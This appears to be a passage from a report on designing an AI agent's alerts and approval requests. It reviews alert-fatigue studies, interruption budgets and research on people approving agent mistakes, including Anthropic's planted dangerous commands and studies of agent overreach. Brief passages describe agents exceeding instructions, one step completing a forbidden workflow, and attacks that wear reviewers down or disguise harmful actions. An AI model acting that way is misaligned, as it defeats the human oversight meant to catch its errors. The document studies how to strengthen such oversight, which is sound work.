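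Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor*, found that nurses in a children's hospital took more than 10 minutes on average to respond to an alarm, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alarms required action. They link the two findings only tentatively in the passage quoted by Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Response times also varied with how long the nurse had been working and the number of patients per nurse, and a slow response to a harmless alarm may be a sensible choice. The data are consistent with alert fatigue, but they don't show how much of the delay it caused.

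### Removing low-value alerts

One remedy is to switch off the least useful alerts. A Baltimore hospital did this in 2014, when it stopped showing drug interaction warnings of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6 to 16.0 percent, but the share of those orders that clinicians cancelled in response rose only from 5.3 to 7.4 percent.

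Even that small rise may not fully reflect a change in behavior. If clinicians had rarely accepted the intermediate warnings, removing them would raise the average acceptance rate without changing how anyone responded to the rest. The alert types that the hospital left alone are a better test. For orders with a single alert, acceptance of duplicate-drug warnings stayed at 7.7 percent, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4 to 17.9 percent. Clinicians had fewer interruptions but did not pay more attention to these alerts. Perhaps alerts on 16 percent of orders were still too many, or five months was too short to break a habit.

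A new agent should start with few alerts, because people who have stopped reading alerts may not start again after a designer removes the excess.

### Ranking alerts by severity

Another remedy is to make serious alerts look and behave differently from minor ones. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One showed all its alerts alike, and the other sorted them into tiers by severity. Clinicians complied with 29 percent of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10 percent at the other.

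For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100 percent with tiers and 34 percent without. But the tiered system used a hard stop for these, so clinicians could not dismiss the warning and proceed, and the 100 percent isn't evidence that they read the warning or agreed with it. The middle tier, which clinicians could dismiss, is more informative. Compliance there was 29 percent, compared with 10 percent for similar alerts at the other hospital. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide about the results, attributes the difference to less alert fatigue, because the tiered hospital showed fewer interruptive alerts. But the comparison covers only two hospitals, and other differences between them could also explain it.

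Priority tiers work only if the agent rarely uses the top one, because a user who gets an "urgent" alert about a parcel delay learns that the label means very little.

### Suppressing repeats

Repeats are good alerts to suppress because the software can detect them without judging their importance. At the Alabama hospital, patients with at least one allergy alert had an average of 11 in a year. In 70 percent of alerts, the patient had received the same drug before. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress 52 to 70 percent of its allergy alerts on the assumption that these patients tolerate the drug.

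The lower figure is much easier to defend because it covers patients who received the drug after someone had recorded the allergy. For the other 18 percent of alerts, the only doses on record came before the allergy was entered, and one of them may have caused the reaction that led to the entry. Even a later dose doesn't show that the patient had no reaction, so the software would need to check what happened afterwards before treating the dose as evidence of safety.

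For bedside monitors, Drew and colleagues recommend an alarm when atrial fibrillation starts or stops, but not while it continues. They also suggest a configurable delay for some measurements, so that brief spikes don't set off alarms. A delay could remove many alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87 percent of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit lasted 30 seconds or less.

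The agent in our example can follow the same rules. It should tell the user once that the insurance renewal is open, and raise it again only if the price changes or the deadline approaches. If the user has said they want to keep their current insurer and has already rejected a cheaper quote, a similar quote counts as a repeat, even from a different company.

### Moving items to a digest

Hospitals can show messages that don't justify an interruption on the screen without using a pop-up. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study*, researchers looked at 4,077 drug pairs, which had produced 158,794 alerts in six months, for low-priority drug-interaction alerts that could be made non-interruptive. They based their proposal on which alerts clinicians overrode, so it doesn't show whether the change would help patients or clinicians.

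Quiet delivery reduces interruptions, but people may still not read the message. The Korean alerts were quiet, and doctors still ignored more than half of the relevant ones. A 40-entry digest would have the same problem. The previous section's evidence for three batches of notifications a day concerned how people felt, not whether they caught important messages. An agent should keep its digest short, put decisions before news, and leave the rest in the log.

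### The risk of removing a true warning

Each of these remedies can hide something important. The Baltimore hospital did not measure harm to patients, and its researchers acknowledge that they may have removed some important warnings. They also cite a study of drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm, which found that alerting only for the most obvious drugs would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk.

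An alert can also help when the recipient overrides it. For example, a doctor may prescribe the drug anyway but order an extra blood test. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant or concerned something the doctor was already handling, perhaps partly because of earlier alerts. Removing all such alerts could bring back some of the old problems.

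A designer should therefore estimate what a filter will miss before switching it on. For a user who gets 10 bills a month, the billing-error detector in the section on thresholds produces about seven alerts a year, of which only one, or 14 percent, is true. Six false alarms a year are a small burden, and removing the alert would lose nearly every error the agent could have caught. The designer should start by filtering detectors that run many times a day.

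Moving a type of alert that may not be worth an interruption to the digest is safer than deleting it, because the user can still find the item and complain that it should have come sooner.

### Interruption budgets

Filters work on one type of message at a time, so a dozen sensible types can still add up to too many messages. An interruption budget caps the total number of discretionary questions or alerts an agent may send during a task or time period.

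*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets of one to three questions per task. Steps that the task's rules require, such as verifying the user's identity or asking for confirmation, do not count towards the budget. Once the agent has used its budget, the software blocks any further discretionary questions and the agent continues without an answer.

A plain count treats every question alike, so Zhang and colleagues also measured how demanding the questions were. The attention cost of a session is

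A = Σ [1 + e(q) + w(q)]

The sum runs over every discretionary question *q*. An AI model scores each question from 0 to 20 for how easy it is to understand and answer (*r*), and from 0 to 10 for how much it was worth asking (*v*). Reading effort is e(q) = 1 − r/20, and avoidability is w(q) = 1 − v/10. A question gets a high *v* only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task depends on it and the user can supply it. Each question therefore adds between 1 and 3 units to the sum.

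Suppose our agent asks, "The electricity bill is $240, twice the usual amount. Should I pay it?" If *r* is 18 and *v* is 9, the total is 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 units. Now suppose the agent sends a rambling message asking which pharmacy the user prefers, although last month's order contains the answer. Here *r* might be 10 and *v* might be 1, so the total would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 units, twice as many.

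To check the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75 percent of the time. Most of this agreement came from the score for whether a question was worth asking. The questions' word count predicted the annotators' judgments only slightly better than chance, so shortening a pointless question does little to make it less annoying.

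#### What the caps saved and lost

The main test used eight language models on 382 tasks in retail, airline and telecom customer service and in online shopping. Without a cap, agents asked 2.84 questions per session on average.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

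Task reward is the benchmark's score for how well the agent completed the task. Agents that asked nothing already earned about 72 percent of the full reward, so the 86 to 94 percent makes the caps look less harmful than they are. The last column shows only the additional reward from asking questions, which a cap of one question cut in half.

Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16 percent. Designers who want a limit should therefore enforce it in the software that delivers the questions, for the same reason that they should enforce the agent's permissions outside the model.

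The best cap on questions depended on the model. GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any of the other six models. When Zhang and colleagues valued one unit of attention at three points of reward, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. The cap should therefore be higher for an agent that asks better questions.

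#### Checking each question against memory

A cap does not determine which questions the agent asks. Zhang and colleagues added a second step, in which the same model reviews each proposed question before the user sees it. It reads a stored copy of everything the user has said, a summary of the task so far, and recent findings. It can then approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it if the answer is already known or the agent can look it up.

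With the same caps, a review using stored memory reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13 percent and lowered the reward by less than one point out of 100. The review removed 20 percent of the questions with the lowest value scores but only 5 percent of those with the highest. Without the stored memory, it removed good and bad questions alike, and agents earned less reward for the same demand on the user's attention.

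In the shopping tasks, the check also sometimes treated options listed on a product page as if the shopper had chosen them, and blocked questions that the agent should have asked. A personal agent could easily make the same mistake, for example by assuming that the user wants a 90-day supply because the pharmacy's website offers one. To avoid this, the agent needs to store what the user said separately from what it found elsewhere.

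#### Simulated users

A language model simulated all the users in these experiments and answered every question without tiring, so the results show how caps affect the number and quality of questions, but not whether a person reads the remaining ones more carefully. The results also depended on how much information the simulated users volunteered. With GPT-6-Astra and a cap of one question, the memory check raised the reward by 11.7 points when users revealed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original instructions. Nobody knows which of these is closer to how real users behave.

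Zhang and colleagues also set their caps per task, in a conversation the user had started. A background agent works on many tasks at once, so it needs a daily budget as well. With a cap of two questions per task, an agent working on ten tasks could still ask 20 questions in a day.

### A daily budget for the running example

On one busy day, our agent has five messages it could send. Each costs the user $2 of attention, as in the section on thresholds, and has an expected benefit of more than $2. If the agent judged them one at a time, it would send all five.

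Suppose that each additional message makes the user 10 percent less likely to read and deal with any of the day's messages. The assumed 10 percent is smaller than the 30 percent that Ancker and colleagues estimated for reminders within one visit. If the agent sends the best *n* messages, their net value is 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ times their combined benefit, minus $2 for each message.

| Message added | Expected benefit | Total value for the day |
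|---|---|---|
| The clinic has moved tomorrow's appointment. | $9 | $7.00 |
| The doubled electricity bill needs a decision by noon. | $6 | $9.50 |
| The dentist has a free slot this afternoon. | $5 | $10.20 |
| A cheaper internet plan is available. | $4 | $9.50 |
| A draft reply to a friend is ready. | $3 | $7.71 |

The best number of messages is three. A fourth would be useful by itself, but sending it lowers the total value because the user pays less attention to the first three. If each extra message reduced attention by only 5 percent, the best number would be four, and at 20 percent it would be two. Three is therefore a reasonable starting cap for this user, and the company can adjust it after seeing how they respond.

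The internet plan and the draft reply can wait for the evening digest, which the agent limits to five items. The agent doesn't need to reach the cap, and on most days it should send fewer than three messages. It should count questions instead of messages, or it could stay within its limit by putting six questions in one text.

A few events need to be exempt from the message budget, such as a suspected fraud in progress or a fall after which the user does not respond. The company should write a short list of these events in advance, because an overconfident agent that can exempt any message it considers important effectively has no budget.

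The agent also needs a different rule from Zhang and colleagues' for when the budget runs out. In their tests, the agent carried on without an answer, which is harmless when the purchase is simulated. If our agent has used its three messages and then finds a bill it may not pay without asking, it must hold the payment, and it should put the question in the digest. If the payment is due before the digest arrives and missing it would do serious harm, the question belongs on the exempt list.

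## Why people approve mistakes

An interruption budget gives the user fewer requests to read, but it doesn't make them refuse the bad ones. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action let through about 40 percent of the overreach, although they saw only 18 requests. One possible cause is habit. After dozens of harmless requests, the user taps "yes" without reading. Users may also defer to the machine, reading the request but trusting its judgment over their own.

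Suppose the agent in our example asks whether to pay a $240 electricity bill. The amount is twice the usual because the supplier has misread the meter. A user acting from habit has approved 30 correct bills and doesn't notice the amount. A user who defers to the agent finds the amount odd but assumes the agent has already checked it.

### Telling habit from deference

People can approve a mistake for different reasons, but the agent's log shows the same quick "yes" in each case. To find the reason, a researcher has to plant mistakes or change what the user sees.

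| What the researcher looks at | Sign of habit | Sign of deference |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes, early and late in a run of harmless requests | The user refuses fewer of them as the run goes on. | The user accepts many from the start. |
| A request in which the agent advises against paying | The user taps "yes" as usual. | The user follows the advice and taps "no". |
| A request with no recommendation | The user still taps "yes". | The user decides for themselves. |
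| What the user remembers afterwards | They can't say what they approved. | They remember it and say the agent seemed sure. |

The first row is the easiest to measure but the least conclusive, because a long run of correct requests also gives the user a reason to trust the agent. That trust is sensible when the agent is almost never wrong and its mistakes do little harm, since reading every request carefully would then waste time.

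People also approve things because they are in a hurry. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Asking users which it was may not help. In an initial 12-participant study of everyday AI use, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often didn't realize their oversight had lapsed.

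An attacker could exploit either weakness. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers at Google DeepMind who anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down with approval requests, and attacks that show reviewers a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

The largest experiment on approval requests comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the programmer for permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated reviewer would make most of these decisions for many subscribers, and reported the test results behind the change.

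Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Even if the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six commands that the reviewer had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

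Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's catch rate did not change with session length. The drop in refusals is consistent with habit, but habit formed during the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on. Some testers may have brought the habit from their normal work. Others may have trusted the agent, failed to understand the command or seen no reason to protect a workspace that wasn't theirs.

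The decline is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the beginning. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester saw the command.

#### What people approve in real use

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but the figure is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are safe. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the user wants all the others, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent.

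The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which is evidence against a general tendency to defer to the agent. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. A programmer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another method, but they have little reason to prefer a different command for listing the files in a folder. The 39 percent figure therefore doesn't show how often people would catch dangerous plans.

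Many users turn off prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent have at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and traces 105 partly to failures of user review. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 they had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear, and some involved both. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they can't show how risky either practice is.

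#### How far the result applies

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, since fewer prompts let its agent work longer without a person. It also chose the dangerous commands, and an automated reviewer may do better on the kinds its maker thinks of. Outside researchers would need the full set of prompts to judge how easily a careful person could have spotted the danger.

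The artificial workspace probably lowered the refusal rate. Testers had no files of their own to lose and were presumably keen to finish the coding task. Anthropic has some evidence from real work, drawn from sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

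An artificial setting can't fully explain Anthropic's 13.6 percent, because participants in Yan's experiment also had nothing of their own at stake and refused about 60 percent of overreach. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", and seven of the 18 actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers had a different job to do, and only one prompt in the session was a planted danger. A personal agent's user is similar to Anthropic's testers, with other things to do and few bad requests to find.

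Even so, 13.6 percent is not an estimate of how often that user would refuse a bad request, because a shell command is harder to read than a bill and nobody has run the same test with household errands. The low starting point and the possible decline are still reasons to test a personal agent's approval step with planted mistakes before relying on it.

### Code reviewers over seven months

Single sessions can't show what happens as people get used to working with agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers of open-source software for up to seven months in 2025. Reviewers could approve a proposed change, request revisions or just comment. The study covers 11,429 of their reviews of changes written by AI agents, with at least ten from each person.

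Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest.

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Only 52 percent of reviewers became more approving between the first and second halves of their reviews, while 28 percent became less approving and 20 percent did not change.

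Reviewers do not appear to have become more lenient towards everyone, because approval of human-written changes fell while approval of agents' changes rose. Yu and colleagues collected reviews of 6,618 changes written by people in the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7 percent for agents' changes and 37.8 percent for people's. By June, the rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1 percent, and the rate for agents' changes was about 10 points higher than that.

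But better code from the agents would have produced the same pattern. All four agents with enough reviews for separate analysis received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure whether their code improved. If it did, the reviewers may have been right to approve more of it. The comparison with human-written code therefore rules out one explanation, but it doesn't show whether reviewers approved more out of habit or because the agents had earned their trust. The comparison also uses monthly averages, because too few reviewers had enough reviews in both periods to be compared with themselves.

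Two other checks have the same limitation. The agents' changes stayed about the same size, but changes of the same size can contain fewer mistakes. In a statistical model, approval was much more closely related to the number of reviews a person had done than to the calendar date, which is evidence against the simple explanation that the agents improved steadily for everyone. But reviewers also learn how to give an agent better instructions and which tasks suit it, so experienced reviewers may see better code than new ones do.

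Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than earned trust does, because comments declined along with refusals, and declined most among reviewers whose approvals rose most. They argue that people who had learned to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. This argument is weaker than it seems, because comments often point out problems, so a reviewer who inspects good code closely will also leave fewer of them. Someone with good evidence that an agent is reliable may also sensibly spend less time checking it.

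The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think changes waited longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time reading them, but the data don't record reading time. A growing backlog could explain the rise in approvals even if habit and trust played no part. Planting known defects in the code at random would settle more of this by showing what share reviewers catch. Earned trust could justify less checking, but only that catch rate would show how many defects get through as a result.

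### Accepting a machine's diagnosis

Medical researchers have studied deference more directly, by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

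| Radiologists | Number | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Repeated tapping can't explain these results, because the radiologists had to rate each image on a scale and their wrong ratings followed the wrong suggestions. The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), resisted better but still got most of the images with wrong suggestions wrong. That group had only five people, though, and none of the radiologists in the study read the images without a suggestion, as Diagnostic Imaging noted. Some of the gap in accuracy may therefore come from correct suggestions helping them.

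Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made the missing comparison between reading with and without AI, using a commercial system instead of a simulated one. Ten readers from England's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The AI had not marked these cancers, so the readers' errors with it were errors of omission. Eye tracking showed that readers also made slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases with AI, 0.44 instead of 0.47.

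The AI did not mislead the readers when it marked something harmless. They correctly cleared 39 percent of these cases with AI and only 21 percent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. With AI, only two did, even though it had marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Perhaps the low scores reassured the readers.

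All the readers used the AI in the second round, so practice or memory could have affected the results. The researchers had also deliberately filled the test with AI errors. Still, a personal agent can fail in the same way. If it reviews the month's bills and questions two, the user may check the rest less closely than they would have without an agent.

#### Advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make it more convincing. In a 2025 randomized trial, Qazi and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had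 inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first choice was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice. About 70 percent of each group consulted the recommendations.

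Some of that gap may not be deference. Physicians who recognized the bad advice and ignored it would still have missed the help that the other group received, and the trial had no group working without AI. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the problem, though it suggests that 20 hours of training doesn't remove it. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes better evidence that wrong advice can be worse than none. In a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the level without AI.

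The experiment most relevant to users of personal agents is by Xu and colleagues (2026), because it included people without medical training. As reported in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, they tested an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions on nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians. Explanations written by a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady.

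By those figures, the explanations help laypeople on average if the AI is right more than about 62 percent of the time. A user with less expertise than a good agent can therefore reasonably defer to it. But approval requests are meant to catch the agent's mistakes, and persuasive explanations do the most harm when the agent is wrong.

People, even physicians, also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Approval requests normally work in that order, since the user first learns about the bill from an agent that proposes to pay it.

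People do not always defer to machines. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75 percent of studies on algorithm aversion found that people distrusted and overrode algorithmic advice, even after being told it was more accurate. The effect was strongest among highly trained experts. Doctors also override drug warnings at high rates, although many of those warnings deserved to be dismissed. But heeding a drug warning usually makes more work for the doctor, while accepting a ready-made diagnosis saves some. Approving a payment the agent has prepared also saves work, so even a user who generally distrusts machines may approve it.

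### Workload, experience and difficulty of checking

Researchers long associated automation bias with multitasking, such as pilots monitoring instruments while flying. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence and found the bias in single tasks too, especially in diagnosis and where the machine's answer was hard to check. They concluded that the bias depends on the mental effort a decision takes, and that multitasking is only one source of that effort. They also found that the literature was fragmented and that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

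According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are handling several tasks, and when they are at the end of a shift. The effect is reportedly strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal, which is consistent with the missed cancers in the study by Taib and colleagues. A reliable personal agent that sends its questions in the evening would meet most of these conditions.

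The evidence on experience is mixed, partly because the word can mean experience with the work or with the technology. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, which draws on a 2012 review of automation bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, reports that people rely less on a machine as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions. But familiarity with the technology can have the opposite effect, leading clinicians to doubt their instincts and accept wrong information. A radiologist with 15 years of practice has an independent opinion to compare with the machine's, while 15 months of using the software only shows that it is usually right.

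The user in our example has some of this kind of expertise. They know better than the agent whether they can get to a 9 a.m. appointment or want to see a particular friend, so they have a good chance of spotting a mistake about either. They know much less about whether a change in their resting pulse matters or whether two medicines are safe together, so an approval request protects them least on the medical questions where a mistake could do the most harm.

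How hard it is to check a request depends on the request as well as the person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever is in setup.py, so the programmer can't judge it without opening the file. "Pay $240 to the electricity company?" has the same problem if the prompt doesn't show last quarter's bill or the meter reading. The user could look up both, but that would take several minutes, and pressing "yes" takes a second.

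More explanation from a model does not necessarily make its answers easier to check. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a misleading answer from a language model often did no better than on their first attempt, or did worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect, although the estimates were very imprecise. The reasoning gave the physicians more of the model's own argument, whereas a meter reading would give our user a fact to test the argument against.

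### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law names automation bias explicitly. Article 14 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, companies must, "as appropriate and proportionate", help overseers remember that they may trust the system's output too much or without thinking. To the same extent, companies must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

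These requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest demand, given that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse with flawed advice. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective as a whole, but it doesn't specify what share of mistakes reviewers must catch, so a company could warn them about automation bias without measuring how many they miss. The standards may eventually require more.

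An agent that handles one person's mail and bills would probably fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. The Act's definition of a "deployer", quoted in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, also excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that adopts a high-risk diagnostic system will have to assign trained people to oversee it, while the user of a personal agent has only the approval screen its developer designed.

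## Designing an approval step that catches errors

A developer can measure an approval screen's catch rate, the share of errors it catches, by planting mistakes. The rate depends partly on the user, but the developer controls much of it through what the screen asks about, what it shows, how easy it is to approve an action, and whether the user or some other software judges the action first.

### Approving actions, plans or consequences

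Most agents ask for approval of one action at a time, just before they take it. The user sees what will happen next but not what led up to it. Suppose the user tells the agent in our example to send the clinic last week's resting pulse and nothing else. The agent exports everything the watch recorded, including heart rhythm and sleep, saves it as readings.csv and asks, "Send readings.csv to the clinic?" The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user approves.

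*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes "cumulative authorization failure," in which the last step looks permissible by itself but completes something the user has forbidden.

A plan shows the user more of the task at once, and programmers reject plans far more often than single commands, as the previous section noted. But the agent writes the plan before doing the work. A user who approves "Renew the home insurance with the cheapest insurer" can't know that the cheapest policy excludes flood damage. Approval of a plan should therefore cover only what the plan spells out. The agent should ask again if a new recipient, a higher amount or an irreversible step comes up.

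Hossain and colleagues instead built a screen to ask users about an action's consequences. It shows the user's original instruction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and one sentence on what the file contains and where it would go. A separate program records each step the agent takes, so the screen doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the user has to compare it with the instruction.

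They tested four screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the instruction.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
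| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of organizing them is less certain. After adjustment, volunteers' approval rate for bad requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on several linked steps, each group approved 7 of 30. Real users would probably do worse on all four screens, since few of the requests they see are bad.

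The model in the section on thresholds shows whether the extra reading is worth it. With a benefit of $10, a harm of $100 and a 0.90 probability that the user wants the action, asking on the first screen is worth about $0.75. Asking on the last screen is worth $3.30 if a question still costs $2 of attention. The last screen takes twice as long, and if that doubles the cost, the value of asking there falls to $1.30. That is still more than the first screen's value, but the last screen would be a poor way to ask about a $5 purchase.

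The consequence screen also needs complete records. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the record from their monitoring program, it detected 64 percent of cumulative violations, down from 86 percent. Their program therefore has a separate result for cases it can't judge. A personal agent will need one too, because the agent's log won't show everything that happens at a bank or pharmacy.

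### What to put in the request

This is a fuller version of the request "Pay $240 to the electricity company?", with the facts the user needs to judge the amount.

| Part of the request | Wording |
|---|---|
| Effect, amount and recipient | Pay $240 to Northside Electric from your checking account on Friday. |
| Reason for asking | Your last four bills were between $110 and $125, and your rule is to ask about anything over $150. |
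| Evidence | The bill is based on a meter reading of 48,310. Open this bill or the last one. |
| What is missing | There is no recent photo of your meter, so nobody has checked the reading. |
| Reversibility | If the reading is wrong, a refund may take several weeks. |
| Choices | Pay $240, ask the supplier to check the reading, or decide tomorrow. |

When an agent explains why it is asking for approval, the user can see which part may be wrong. Poly and colleagues link excessive overrides and alert fatigue to drug alerts that appear without an explanation. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* recommends telling clinicians when the software lacks data it needs. Both are reasonable guides for designing an agent's requests, although neither shows how many more errors people catch as a result.

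The approval request should show the amount and recipient from the payment command itself, because the agent's summary could be wrong or influenced by an attacker. If the amount or recipient changes after the user approves, the approval should no longer be valid.

The request leaves out any argument for paying. An agent could easily supply one, such as "Cold weather probably explains the increase", but it would be wrong here because the supplier has misread the meter. In the skin-diagnosis experiment, persuasive explanations worsened laypeople's judgment when the AI was wrong. Hossain and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) as evidence that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make the advice easier to verify. They also cite a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which a display of an agent's steps helped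 people find errors faster but raised their false confidence.

The consequence screen is itself a kind of explanation, and its summaries were correct in the experiment. Hossain and colleagues say the next step is to show people wrong or incomplete summaries and measure whether they notice.

### How hard it should be to say yes

The developer can also decide how much effort approval takes. The user might tap once, type a reason, or have to leave the agent and do the task themselves. Hospital alerts range similarly from soft stops to hard stops. A soft stop lets the clinician continue, sometimes after giving a reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a blood pressure alert that made clinicians choose from a list that included "will discuss with patient" and "other". A hard stop prevents the clinician from continuing alone.

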